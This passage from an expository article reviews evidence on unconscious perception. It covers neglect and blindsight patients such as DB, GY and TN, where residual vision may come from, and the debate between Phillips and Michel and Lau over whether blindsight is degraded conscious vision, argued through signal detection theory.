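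Suppose the drawing shows a tree and the letters are "tr". In the exclusion version, someone who saw the tree will avoid the word and answer, say, "train". But if the drawing brought the word to mind without the person being aware of the drawing, they have no reason to avoid "tree" and may wrongly give it as the answer. Partial awareness should therefore reduce these errors, whereas in a priming experiment it could produce the effect by itself. The table shows how often each group answered with the name of the object in the drawing. The last row shows how often people gave the same names by chance, when there was no drawing.

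| Drawing | Patients, inclusion | Patients, exclusion | Healthy people, inclusion | Healthy people, exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the left | 32% | 19% | 91% | 5% |
| On the right | 75% | 16% | 88% | 8% |
| None | 9% | 7% | 10% | 9% |

Let A be the proportion of drawings a person perceives with awareness, and U the chance that a drawing influences the answer without awareness. If the two are independent, then:

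- inclusion answers = A + U(1 − A)
- exclusion errors = U(1 − A)

Subtracting the second from the first gives A. For drawings on the patients' left, A is 0.319 − 0.194, or about 0.13, and U is 0.194/0.875, or about 0.22. For drawings on the right, A averaged 0.59 and U was 0.39. The unconscious influence was also weaker on the left, which again suggests that the patients' perception there was impaired, not just cut off from awareness. Esterman and colleagues suggest that simple visual features may be enough for semantic priming, but that the brain must combine them to come up with the object's name.

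The study's main evidence for unconscious perception is that patients wrongly used the name of a left-hand drawing in 19% of the exclusion trials, compared with 7% when there was no drawing. With 16 trials of each kind, that is about two extra errors per patient, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. The test of whether U was above zero gave a much stronger result, but it did not allow for names that patients would have given by chance.

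The patients made almost as many errors with drawings on the right, where they were aware of more. Some of their errors may therefore have come from difficulty following the instruction to avoid a word. The method also doesn't completely avoid the problem of the response criterion, since a patient with only a vague impression of a tree might not trust it enough to reject the word.

Esterman and colleagues concluded that the patients had no awareness of the drawings on the left, because A was not significantly above zero. But the study had ten patients, who varied a great deal, so the true average of A could be as high as about 0.36. Even so, the exclusion errors are harder to explain by partial awareness than most of the priming results.

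Much of the apparent gap between what patients process and what they are aware of disappears when experimenters make the tests more comparable. The best evidence that some of the gap remains is the difference Verfaellie and colleagues found between matching and identification, together with these exclusion errors. Both effects come from small groups of patients, and neither shows that patients understand a neglected scene in any detail.

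The same problem persists in recent work with healthy people, who can complete many more trials. Amerio, Peters and Cleeremans (2024) showed volunteers pairs of lines with a slight sideways offset. The lines either appeared for 1 to 3 milliseconds or were followed by another image that made them hard to see. The researchers measured awareness with a test designed to be free of response bias. Some results pointed to perception without awareness, but none was conclusive.

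## Blindsight: correct guesses about stimuli reported as unseen

People with blindsight can answer direct questions about lights, lines and movements that they say they cannot see, but only after an experimenter persuades them to guess. On some tests they are almost always right. People with prosopagnosia or neglect, by contrast, usually do badly on direct questions about things they failed to recognise or notice.

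### From monkeys to patient DB

Until the 1970s, damage to the primary visual cortex seemed to affect people and monkeys differently. In *Type-2 Blindsight*, Foley and Kentridge recount that monkeys without this area could still detect visual stimuli and tell them apart, whereas people with damage there said they were blind. But in 1917 George Riddoch had described soldiers with bullet wounds to the visual cortex who were conscious of moving or flickering things in parts of the visual field where they were otherwise blind. Researchers generally assumed that any vision left after such an injury would be conscious.

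Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, describes a monkey, Helen, whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. A year after the operation she seemed completely blind. Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's student, played with her and offered her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple, and seven years later she could run around an arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts. Humphrey suspected that she still doubted she could see, because when she was frightened she stumbled about as if in the dark.

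Monkeys may have seemed to see more than people partly because they took a different kind of test. A monkey cannot say whether it sees a light, so experimenters reward it for reaching to the right place or choosing the right panel. Doctors had asked their patients whether they saw anything. In 1973 Pöppel, Held and Frost instead asked patients to guess where a stimulus was. A year later Weiskrantz and his colleagues published similar experiments with DB, who had lost the left half of his visual field when surgeons removed his right primary visual cortex along with a growth.

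*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises the experiments Weiskrantz's group ran with DB. When a light flashed in his blind area, he moved his eyes to where he guessed it had been, but his eye movements corresponded only weakly to its position. When he reached for it with a finger, the correspondence was very clear, especially for larger stimuli. He could also distinguish an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance, again doing better with larger ones. If the group had recorded only his eye movements, they would have greatly underestimated what he could do.

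DB was astonished by the results. He had thought his guesses were completely random, according to Scientific American. Weiskrantz named the ability blindsight and defined it as visual capacity "in the absence of acknowledged awareness". The word "acknowledged" leaves open that a patient may be aware of something he does not report.

*Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes an experiment in which Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig later tested whether monkeys also have blindsight. The monkeys had lost the primary visual cortex on one side but could still locate patches of light very well in the affected half of the visual field. Cowey and Stoerig then trained them, using only the unaffected half, to press a separate panel whenever there was no light. When a light appeared in the affected half, the monkeys consistently pressed the "no light" panel. A person with blindsight would do the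 same, but a monkey might also press that panel if the light looked too faint or too unlike those used in training.

### Patient GY

Researchers have never mapped DB's injury carefully, because surgeons left metal clips in his brain. They know much more about GY, whom *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) calls the most extensively studied patient. When GY was eight, a traffic accident caused bleeding inside his skull, and he lost almost all the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere. The small part that survived, at the very back, serves the centre of gaze. GY says he lost all the vision to his right, and that as a boy he "used to walk into lamp-posts".

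Standard tests confirm what GY says. In one, a bright white patch, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, flashed at many places in his visual field. He consistently reported seeing nothing on the right, except along the midline and within about three degrees of the centre.

In *Residual vision in multiple retinal locations within a scotoma* (1997), Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz gave GY a test whose results are harder to explain away. Each trial had two 600-millisecond intervals. During one of them, a black circle about as wide as a little finger at arm's length flashed three times in his blind area, and GY had to say which one. He also reported whether he was aware of anything, and he rarely said he was.

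GY scored above chance at eight of the 15 locations tested. Guessing alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. He improved at three more locations when he knew in advance where the circle would appear. With a brighter display and more distinct intervals, he scored above chance at all but two locations.

As with any forced choice, these scores show that his brain detected the circle, but not whether he had a weak impression of it that he did not count as awareness.

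### What patients can and cannot discriminate

GY has told directions of movement apart with almost perfect accuracy in some conditions, and he can distinguish emotional facial expressions better than chance. Weiskrantz also found that GY could copy the straight and curved paths of a moving target with his hand throughout the blind half of his visual field.

*Blindsight and shape perception* (1998) reports on two people who were blind in the right half of the visual field. As they reached for objects there, they shaped their hands in advance to fit each object's shape, size and orientation. They did less well when asked to pick which of six letters had been flashed in the blind area. They improved with practice but scored only slightly above chance.

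Weiskrantz considers the ability to respond to colour perhaps the most surprising. Stoerig and Cowey measured how sensitive three patients were to different wavelengths of light in their blind areas. Sensitivity was up to ten times lower than normal, but it varied with wavelength in the usual way. Patients could also guess which of two wavelengths they had been shown, even when these were fairly close together, though they said they had no experience of the stimuli. GY could name colours but said he did not consciously perceive any.

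Gazzaniga, Fendrich and Wessinger (1994), in *Blindsight Reconsidered*, are more cautious about the colour studies. They point out that researchers often placed the stimuli close to areas of normal vision without controlling eye movements, so a small eye movement could have brought a stimulus into an area where the patient could see.

Patients have more trouble with very fine detail, and large shapes are also hard for them. Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind* reports that they detect striped patterns best when the stripes are about as wide as the slats of a venetian blind seen from 1.5 to 4.5 metres away.

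Blindsight can depend on how abruptly a stimulus appears and disappears. GY was at chance at detecting a patch of light that came on gradually, under conditions that suit normal vision. His performance became almost perfect when the light came on and went off only slightly more abruptly. A patient who fails one test may therefore have blindsight for other stimuli.

### Type 1 and type 2

Foley and Kentridge argue that most people with blindsight report awareness of some stimuli and not of others. A stimulus is more likely to produce awareness if, for example, it contrasts strongly with its background or appears suddenly. Foley and Kentridge therefore consider it a mistake to speak, as researchers often do, of type 1 patients, who report no awareness, and type 2 patients, who report some. In their view, the types describe the conditions of a test rather than kinds of people.

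GY's results on a movement test fit this account. A spot moved in one of two directions across his blind area. He pressed one key to report the direction and a commentary key to report whether he had any experience at all of the event. As the contrast between spot and background fell, he reported awareness on far fewer trials but still judged the direction well. He also judged it well at speeds below about 15 degrees of visual angle per second, where he reported no awareness.

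Patients differ in how often they report sensing a stimulus. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* describes eight people with blind areas caused by brain damage. All of them sometimes reported conscious vision or some other sensation when a stimulus appeared there, four on more than 10% of trials and four on fewer. One was "confident about color but not shape", while another could sense only that there was movement. In some cases the people who seldom reported anything had moved their eyes and looked straight at the stimulus.

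These experiences are hard to describe. Foley and Kentridge collect descriptions such as dark shadows, white halos and "as if a finger is pointing through the screen". Patients often use such visual words while insisting that they see nothing.

Foley and Kentridge disagree about how to classify such experiences. Foley argues that they are visual because they depend on light reaching the eye and on parts of the brain that also serve normal vision. Kentridge replies that the processing behind type 1 blindsight is very different from that behind normal sight, so any accompanying experience is unlikely to resemble normal seeing. Their positions overlap, since Foley also thinks the experience is highly degraded and abnormal. Neither argument shows whether patients have some experience on trials where they report none.

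### Routes around the primary visual cortex

Signals from the eye normally reach the primary visual cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and then a broad band of fibres called the optic radiation. But the retina sends fibres to ten different places in the brain. According to Weiskrantz, there are five times as many fibres outside the main route as there are in the auditory nerve, so they could carry a lot of information.

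One route runs through the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, and then through the thalamus to visual areas beyond the primary one. Another reaches those areas through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that also receives fibres directly from the retina. In a more direct route, some cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus survive the loss of the primary visual cortex and send fibres straight to other visual areas, including hMT+/V5, which responds strongly to movement.

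Brain scans favour the direct connection. *Subcortical pathways to extrastriate visual cortex underlie residual vision following bilateral damage to V1* (Ajina and Bridge, 2019) discusses scans of the fibres between the lateral geniculate nucleus and hMT+/V5 in patients with damage on one side. Only the patients with blindsight had a connection resembling that of healthy people.

Gazzaniga and colleagues found that an intact superior colliculus may not be enough for blindsight. They tested a 34-year-old woman after surgery had destroyed her primary visual cortex on one side but left the colliculus and neighbouring visual areas unharmed. She looked accurately at targets in the good half of her visual field but was at chance in the blind half. However, DB had also done poorly with eye movements and much better when he pointed, so a different response might have revealed some vision in her too.

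### Islands of spared cortex

Blindsight may depend on small patches of primary visual cortex that survive an injury, rather than on signals that bypass this area. The patches might be enough for good guesses but not for normal sight. Gazzaniga and colleagues argue this from the case of CLT, a 55-year-old man who had lost the left half of his visual field after a stroke. They used a device that tracks the eyes and moves the image with them, so that a stimulus always falls on the same part of the retina. In a two-interval forced choice, CLT could detect stimuli in one isolated spot about one degree across, with complete blindness around it, although he reported no awareness of the stimuli.

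Secondary pathways would probably serve a much wider area, so the small size of the spot suggests that a piece of cortex survived. A scan showed some surviving tissue in the relevant region. Weiskrantz objects that this tissue might instead have served the part of CLT's central vision that was still normal.

The objection partly applies to DB too. Over the years, his blind area shrank from half of his visual field to part of the lower left quarter. It contained a patch of partly preserved vision about ten degrees across. Gazzaniga and colleagues conclude that researchers had overestimated the damage to his cortex. They add that researchers did not monitor his eye movements in many of the experiments.

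GY's blindsight is harder to explain in this way. Kentridge and colleagues used several methods to minimise the effects of eye movements, including an image that moved with his eyes, and found that he could still detect stimuli at widely separated locations. He would need many islands to cover them all. Weiskrantz and others found none when they used the method that had revealed CLT's. A scan of GY's brain while he watched moving stimuli showed activity in hMT+/V5 but none in the primary visual cortex.

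GY was injured at the age of eight, and Gazzaniga and colleagues suggest that his brain may have reorganised as he grew up. Later scans did find unusual connections. His abilities may therefore not show what an adult's brain can do soon after the same injury.

Monkeys provide the clearest evidence that vision can survive without any primary visual cortex, because researchers can remove all of it and check afterwards that none is left. Gazzaniga and colleagues reply that monkeys keep far more vision after this operation than people do after similar damage. The best human evidence therefore comes from people with little or no sign of a working primary visual cortex. *Visual activation of extra-striate cortex in the absence of V1 activation* (Bridge, Hicks and colleagues, 2010) reports brain scans of SBR, a young man with damage to this area on both sides. Visual stimuli activated hMT+/V5 in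 both hemispheres but produced no significant activity in the primary visual cortex.

A simpler explanation for the correct guesses is that light from a stimulus in the blind area scatters inside the eye and reaches the part of the retina that serves normal vision. Experimenters can test this with the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. Weiskrantz reports that patients could not detect a stimulus placed on the blind spot, but reliably detected the same stimulus in the blind area around it. Scattered light should have let them detect it in both places.

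The explanation may differ between patients. *Conscious vision in blindness* describes a patient who reports consciously seeing moving but not stationary things across a large blind area. The researchers think spared parts of the primary visual cortex are the most likely cause. This patient's vision and CLT's may depend on surviving cortex, while GY's depends on other routes.

### The 2025 lesion-mapping study

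Most blindsight studies test fewer than ten patients, often chosen because they perform well. In two earlier studies of 20 and 25 patients, only about a fifth showed signs of blindsight. Willis, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, combined brain scans and test results from 39 people with damage to the primary visual cortex, most of whom had had a stroke. They counted any above-chance performance in the blind area as residual vision, whether or not the patient was aware of the stimuli.

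In every test, a stimulus appeared for half a second in one of two intervals, and the patient had to say which one. All 39 patients did this with a patch of drifting stripes, and smaller groups also did it with moving dots or with pictures of faces and outdoor scenes. They only had to detect the pictures, not recognise them.

| Stimulus | Patients tested | Median score (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
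| Drifting stripes, high contrast | 39 | 85% |
| Moving dots | 24 | 54% |
| Faces and scenes | 19 | 64% |

More than half the patients beat chance with the stripes, so residual vision may be more common than the older studies suggested. But the score for stripes came from only 20 trials, and a patient needed 15 correct answers to count as better than chance. A patient whose true accuracy was 65% would fall short about three times in four. Some of the patients whom Willis and colleagues classed as at chance may therefore have had weak residual vision.

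The amount of damage to the primary visual cortex did not predict scores on any of the tests, but none of the eight patients with damage to hMT+/V5 showed residual vision for moving dots or pictures. Six of them were also at chance with the stripes, while the other two, who had lost 2% and 20% of the area, did well.

An intact hMT+/V5 was not enough, though, because seven patients with no damage there were at chance even with the stripes. To find out what else might be wrong, Willis and colleagues divided the brain images into tiny cubes and tested whether damage to each cube was associated with lower scores for stripes, allowing for the overall size of the injury. The cubes that showed this association were in the optic radiation, towards the side of the brain and close to hMT+/V5. They partly overlapped the direct connection from the lateral geniculate nucleus to hMT+/V5.

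This fits the earlier scans, and it would explain why a patient can have an intact motion area and no residual vision, since the area is of little use if signals cannot reach it. But the optic radiation also supplies the primary visual cortex, so damage to it could cut off either a surviving island of that cortex or a route around it. The result therefore does not settle the dispute between the two explanations. The lack of a relationship with damage to the primary cortex does not settle it either, because Willis and colleagues measured that damage across the whole area but tested each patient's vision at only one location, where a small island might have survived.

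They did not measure awareness systematically. Their results help explain why some people can detect stimuli in a blind area, but not why those people often deny seeing anything.

### Answers that depend on prompting

DB deliberately pointed at lights, and GY deliberately reported the direction of a moving spot. FE's sweating at his relatives' faces and PH's slower responses when an irrelevant face appeared were involuntary. Like DB and GY, patients in the burning house experiment chose deliberately, but they chose only where they would like to live, while GY answered questions about the stimulus itself. By Burge's standard, GY's answers are better evidence of knowledge than a change in reaction time.

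Yet people with blindsight rarely use this ability unless someone asks them to. Weiskrantz notes that they are often uncomfortable about guessing, and say they are only guessing even when they do very well. According to Humphrey, DB did not feel that his correct answers had anything to do with him. A person with normal sight who notices a cup can decide to pick it up, mention it or ignore it, but a patient who believes there is nothing in front of him has no reason to do any of these things.

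Stimuli in the blind area can affect a patient without prompting. In one experiment, people took longer to respond to a light in the good half of the visual field if another stimulus had appeared in the blind half just before. Unseen stimuli can also change the size of a patient's pupils. These effects resemble the indirect signs of face recognition. However, patients seem to need prompting to use information about the stimuli deliberately.

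Walking around obstacles is an intermediate case. Augusto considers it more impressive than correct guessing because no experimenter makes the patient choose between answers. A man known as TN, who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides, could find his way through a room full of obstacles. But Scientific American's *Blindsight* recounts that in 2008 researchers had to persuade him to walk down a corridor without his cane. Once he started walking, he presumably didn't need a separate prompt for each obstacle.

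TN later seemed to need less prompting. De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna (2025) report in *On the bright side of blindsight* that, with time and effort, he could detect coloured objects, especially red ones, and that he said he was fully aware of the colour. They argue that neither type 1 nor type 2 blindsight describes this. Humphrey adds that TN made unprompted comments about things he perceived, but maintained that he had no visual sensations anywhere in his visual field.

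In Block's terms, TN seems to have access to the colour, because he can report it, but he denies having the experience that normally goes with seeing it. He may be right, or his experience may be so unlike his former vision that he does not call it a visual sensation. Naturalistic observations of one man measure his abilities less exactly than a forced-choice test would.

Humphrey suggests that TN notices more than other patients because he has no normal vision left. Most people with blindsight still see normally in half of the visual field, and that vision may be so dominant that they overlook what they can perceive in the other half. If so, patients with damage on both sides should volunteer information more often than patients like GY. Such patients are rare. TN's injury also did relatively little damage outside the primary visual cortex, which may also explain his unusual abilities.

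A patient's need for prompting does not show whether their vision is unconscious. A patient who experiences nothing in the blind area would have to be told when to guess, but so might a patient who has a faint or unfamiliar experience and has learned not to trust it.

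## The dispute over whether blindsight is conscious

The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that people with blindsight may see consciously but rarely say so. On his account, a patient such as GY has a conscious impression of a light in his blind area, but it is so weak and so unlike ordinary sight that he says he sees nothing. The same impression guides him when an experimenter makes him guess. Most researchers think instead that he guesses from information he is not conscious of.

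Phillips thinks blindsight differs from normal sight in more than dimness. Patients are about a hundred times less sensitive to contrast in the blind area than people with normal vision, and they seem to lose all perception of shapes and objects there. The patient DB could tell an X from an O, but Weiskrantz later found that he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he had apparently been relying on the orientation of the lines. According to Phillips, patients may experience little more than one place or moment standing out from its surroundings.

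Campion, Latto and Smith had raised the same possibility in 1983, describing blindsight as no more than "the effect of using different decision criteria with degraded vision". They argued that researchers should prefer this simpler explanation on the evidence then available. Psychologists had already applied the argument to healthy people. In early experiments, people complained that they could not see a dim or distant stimulus, yet guessed correctly what it was. One researcher thought this tended to prove that a second, hidden self existed. Signal detection theorists later pointed out that a faint conscious impression would be enough to explain the correct guesses.

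Phillips makes a stronger claim than Campion and his colleagues did, because he thinks degraded conscious vision best explains the evidence collected since. *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (Phillips, 2021) also argues that researchers should start by assuming that all perception is conscious, because any theory of perception needs a conscious signal and a response criterion, and the usual account of blindsight adds a second, unconscious signal. But this simplicity favours Phillips's account only if it explains the results equally well.

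### Yes/no detection and forced choice

In 1998, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured GY's criterion in three experiments, which Brogaard and Gatzia describe in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*. In the first, a white disc appeared in GY's blind area on some trials but not others, and he said whether he saw something. In other blocks of trials, he said "yes" if he saw something and otherwise guessed whether there had been a disc. In a third kind of block, the disc appeared in one of two intervals, and he chose which one.

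Phillips reports that GY's criterion was 1.87 when he answered yes or no, but close to zero when he guessed or chose an interval. With a sensitivity (d′) of 1, someone with a criterion of 1.87 would say "yes" to about 9% of the discs and still choose the right interval 76% of the time. Much of GY's apparent blindness in yes/no tests could therefore come from his high criterion.

Brogaard and Gatzia object that forced choice removes the effect of the criterion, so a biased criterion cannot explain GY's good scores. This is true, but Phillips uses the criterion to explain why GY says "no", not why he scores well. The evidence that GY is unaware of the stimuli consists largely of those "no" answers.

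A high criterion would not be a sufficient explanation if GY were also more sensitive in one test than in the other. To compare the tests, researchers use the √2 rule. Suppose a subject subtracts the evidence in the second interval from the evidence in the first. The difference averages d′ when the stimulus comes first and −d′ when it comes second, so the two averages are 2d′ apart. As in any two-interval forced choice, the difference has a standard deviation of √2. Therefore:

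- distance between the two averages, in standard deviations = 2d′/√2 = √2 × d′

Sensitivity calculated this way from forced choice should be about 1.41 times the sensitivity in a yes/no test with the same stimulus.

In their other two experiments, Azzopardi and Cowey compared the tests using stationary stripes and then moving bars and dots. GY's results fit the rule for moving stimuli, but for stationary ones his sensitivity in forced choice was higher than the rule predicts. Healthy people's results fit the rule, as did GY's in the good half of his visual field. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar discrepancy in two macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys were more sensitive in forced choice than in yes/no detection, but only in the affected half of the visual field.

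Many researchers concluded that GY had some information about stationary stimuli that he could use for guessing but not for detection, as one would expect if it were unconscious. In 2001, however, Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that his criterion might simply have been unstable. A drifting criterion adds false alarms at some times and misses at others, which makes the subject look less sensitive than he is. If the criterion varies with a standard deviation of s, then:

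- measured yes/no sensitivity = d′/√(1 + s²)

For example, suppose someone has a true d′ of 1.5 and a criterion that varies as much as the evidence does (s = 1). His measured d′ will be 1.06, which predicts 77% correct in forced choice under the √2 rule. He will actually get 86% right, because the varying criterion does not affect forced choice. He will seem to have extra information when guessing, although he uses the same signal in both tests. Azzopardi and Cowey also found that GY's answers depended on his previous answers in a way consistent with an unstable criterion.

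This explanation still has to account for the difference between stationary and moving stimuli. Phillips suggests that people need experience to keep a criterion steady. For instance, they judge whether a line is vertical more consistently than whether it is tilted by 13 degrees, because they have more practice with verticals. In everyday life, GY makes almost no use of stationary things in his blind area, but he may make some use of movement there.

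In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, a 2021 reply to Phillips, Michel and Lau call this speculative, since nobody has shown that patients make more use of movement than of stationary things in daily life. They suggest that GY's criterion for stationary stimuli was unstable because he had no conscious experience of them to guide it. He was sometimes aware of movement, which would have made his criterion for moving stimuli easier to maintain.

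An unstable criterion therefore fits both accounts. Phillips also cites evidence that the √2 rule is unreliable in general, but this does not explain why GY's results violated it only for stationary stimuli in his blind area.

### The exclusion task

In 2008, Persaud and Cowey tried to show that GY could not control how he used what he saw. They showed him a patch of stripes in the upper or lower part of one side of his visual field. He had to say where it was in one version of the task and where it was not in the other. Awareness should prevent errors in the second version, as it should for the neglect patients who had to avoid naming a drawing.

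In his good field, GY did better in both versions as the contrast increased. In his blind field, he made more errors at higher contrast when told to avoid the stripes. At high contrast, he picked their location on 64% of trials when told to choose it and on 62% when told to avoid it. Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information was unconscious, since he would otherwise have used it to avoid the stripes.

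Phillips replies that GY may have chosen the place with the stronger impression unless he was sure that he saw the stripes there, in which case he switched to the other place. With a high criterion for "seeing", he would almost never switch, and his answers would be nearly the same in both versions of the task. The exclusion task therefore does not avoid the problem of the criterion, even though the patient never has to say whether he saw anything.

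GY could have done much better without feeling sure of anything. If he had guessed where the stripes were and then named the other place, he would have picked their location on only about 36% of trials. It is unclear why unconscious information should prevent this, because he was making a slow, deliberate choice in both versions of the task. Perhaps he saw no point in reversing an answer he considered a guess. That would be an understandable mistake whether he had a faint experience of the stripes or none.

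### Equal accuracy but different reports of awareness

Weiskrantz thought that comparing GY's two visual fields provided better evidence. Experimenters can weaken a stimulus in the good field until GY is no more accurate there than in the blind field, but he still reports awareness mostly in the good field. If his awareness depended only on his accuracy, he should report it about equally often in both fields.

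Phillips answers that people can do equally well at a task for different reasons. A colour-blind driver uses a traffic light's position to tell that it means stop, while someone who cannot recognise shapes or arrangements might rely on its colour. They are equally accurate, but their experiences differ. Likewise, GY may have an odd impression in the blind field that lets him perform as well as he does with ordinary sight, but that he is less willing to call awareness.

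Something similar happens in healthy people. In 2006 Lau and Passingham briefly showed volunteers a diamond or a square, followed by a second figure that made it harder to see. People were equally accurate at identifying the shape when the delay was 33 or 104 milliseconds, but they reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay. Jannati and Di Lollo later found that the two figures fuse into one at the shorter delay and look separate at the longer one. People could identify the shape from the fused figure but were less inclined to say they had seen it.

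Several researchers asked GY to bet on his answers to avoid relying on his reports of awareness. In a 2007 study he was right on 70% of detection trials but placed the best bet on only 48%. Phillips urges caution because GY may have bet low out of a dislike of losing, and because a player could earn the most by always betting high, without knowing which answers were right.

Michel and Lau rely on a 2011 study by Persaud and others, which made GY equally accurate in his good and blind fields. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field. Yet he was just as willing to bet on his answers in the blind field, so a greater fear of losing there cannot explain the difference. However, his bets followed his accuracy less closely in the blind field. He knew that he was generally doing well there but was worse at telling which of his answers were right.

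If GY was also equally good at detecting the stimuli in both fields, his reports imply that his criterion for reporting awareness was about 1.7 standard deviations higher in the blind field. Michel and Lau doubt that boredom, caution or expectations would raise that criterion so much without affecting his bets. They cite evidence that healthy people find it hard to keep different criteria for stimuli in different places. They also point out that, within the blind field, changing a stimulus's contrast, speed or position can change GY's reports without a matching change in his accuracy.

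Phillips can explain the equal betting if GY understood the two questions differently. A bet depends on whether the answer is likely to be right, while a report of awareness may depend on whether the experience seems visual. But this does not explain why his bets followed his accuracy less closely. To explain that, Phillips must also assume that some information was lost between the answer and the bet. This is plausible, since healthy people also judge their own accuracy imperfectly. Phillips also notes that GY's bets in the blind field seem to have followed his accuracy better than chance, which would be surprising if he had no awareness at all.

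Michel and Lau add that, with training, people can learn to use very unfamiliar experiences, such as those produced by devices that turn images into sounds or touch. GY had lived with his condition for decades and taken part in many experiments, but he still could not judge his individual answers properly. This counts against the idea that his experience was merely strange, but less against the idea that it was very faint, because practice may not help much with a noisy signal.

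The result also matters for other research on the basis of consciousness in the brain, which often compares conditions in which people are equally accurate but differ in reported awareness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (January 2026), likens this to holding bone length constant to study the effects of height. If a conscious perception largely consists of a strong signal, the method removes most of what it is supposed to reveal. Michel and Lau have defended the method by citing blindsight as a case in which consciousness does not track signal strength. That defence is much weaker if Phillips is right about blindsight.

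### A criterion within perception

GY could have a high criterion without being reluctant to report an experience. Michel and Lau distinguish the response criterion, which determines what a person says, from a perceptual criterion, which determines whether activity in the visual system produces an experience. Nerve cells that respond to elephants are sometimes active when there is no elephant, but people do not constantly have faint experiences of elephants. Michel and Lau infer that such activity must exceed some level before it affects experience.

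On this view, GY's injury weakened the signals from his blind area, but his perceptual criterion stayed too high. He says "no" because he experiences nothing, although the signals are still good enough to guide his guesses. Signal detection theory gives the same result whether the high criterion applies to what he perceives or to how he responds.

Michel and Lau cite illusions as evidence that some shifts in the measured criterion are perceptual. When people hear two beeps with a single flash, for example, they may see two flashes. This can show up as a change in criterion, although they are reporting what they seem to see. In another experiment, researchers changed the criterion of mice by altering activity in the primary visual cortex. The changes varied unpredictably from one stimulus to the next, probably too fast for the mice to adjust their strategy.

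Phillips doubts that researchers need a separate perceptual criterion. He thinks a response criterion better explains GY's reports because they change with the instructions and the available answers. These should affect what GY says more than what he experiences. Michel and Lau accept that patients also have a response criterion, which instructions can shift. A change in GY's answers therefore does not rule out a perceptual criterion.

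They also ask what evidence Phillips would accept. If every difference in criterion is by definition only a difference in reporting, two equally sensitive conditions could never differ in awareness. Peters, Ro and Lau had warned in *Who's afraid of response bias?* (2016) that trying too hard to avoid criterion effects can mislead researchers. A measure that removes every effect of the criterion might also remove a real difference in experience.

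### Changing the question

GY's reports depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2001 Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white patch at many places in his visual field. He responded to almost nothing in the blind half when they told him to press a key if he saw something, but he responded across large parts of it when they told him to press if he was aware of something. Weiskrantz had reported a similar change in another patient, EY, who could reach for a light but said "it does not actually look like a light".

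Phillips takes this as evidence of conscious vision that GY hesitates to call seeing. He also cites the trials in which Kentridge and colleagues told GY in advance where the black circle would appear. At two locations, GY chose the right interval on 98% and 97% of trials and reported awareness on 65% and 62%. GY said he was "seeing a lot".

Michel and Lau reply that a patient can know that something appeared without being conscious of what it was. For example, he might have learned that his eyes tend to move when a stimulus appears, and be aware of the movement. This could explain why GY pressed the key more often when the instruction mentioned awareness, but it doesn't easily explain why he said he was seeing a lot.

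Researchers have also given patients more than two possible answers. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested GR, a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. She had to identify a triangle, circle or square, so she would be right a third of the time by guessing. In one experiment she also said whether she had seen the shape, and in the next she rated her experience on the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale. The table gives her results for the blind area.

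| Scale | GR's report | Trials | Shape correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Seen | 7 | 6 |
| | Not seen | 26 | 12 |
| Four answers | Clear image | 7 | 7 |
| | Almost clear image | 11 | 8 |
| | Weak glimpse | 12 | 3 |
| | Not seen | 3 | 0 |

GR identified 18 of the 33 shapes in each experiment. In the second, where she could choose among four answers to describe how clearly she saw a shape, she reported at least a weak glimpse on 30 trials. She seems to have said "seen" in the first experiment only when she had a clear image. Because her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, Overgaard and colleagues concluded that she had degraded conscious vision.

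The first experiment is weak evidence that GR had blindsight at all. She was right on 12 of the 26 trials on which she reported seeing nothing, and guessing alone would produce a score at least that high about 12% of the time. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, also point out that the 33 shapes appeared at 11 locations and for three different durations. GR may have reported clear images mainly where some of her vision had survived, and experienced nothing elsewhere.

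Mazzi and colleagues therefore ran many more trials, always at the same location, with SL, a 45-year-old woman who had lost her left primary visual cortex to a stroke. In the first experiment, she said whether she had perceived a feature or guessed it. When she said she had guessed, she still scored above chance, with 57% correct for orientation, 60% for colour, 61% for contrast and 55% for the direction of a moving bar. In a second experiment, she rated her visual experience on a four-point scale, and she did better than chance only when she reported some experience.

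This result supports Phillips less strongly than it seems to because, as Michel and Lau point out, SL was at chance in four of the five tasks in the second experiment, though she reported some awareness on more than half the trials. In those four tasks there was no accurate guessing to explain, and whatever awareness she had did not help her identify the feature. SL was also asked different questions in the two experiments, so she could honestly say both that she had guessed the colour of a patch and that she had briefly glimpsed it.

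In *Dissociation between objective and subjective perceptual experiences* (2019), Clémentine Garric and her colleagues studied 17 patients who had lost vision on one side, concentrating on the eight whose loss was complete. The patients had to identify letters and rate their experience on a scale that allowed for non-visual experiences. According to *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, the five ratings ranged from seeing nothing to seeing the letter clearly, and the middle one was "I felt something".

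Only one of the eight patients met the criteria for blindsight. Four showed the reverse pattern, which the researchers called blindsense. They rated letters differently from blanks but could not identify the letters. This may partly be because detecting a letter takes less information than naming it. But three of the four also scored at chance on a detection task, so the graded scale seems to have picked up information that that task missed.

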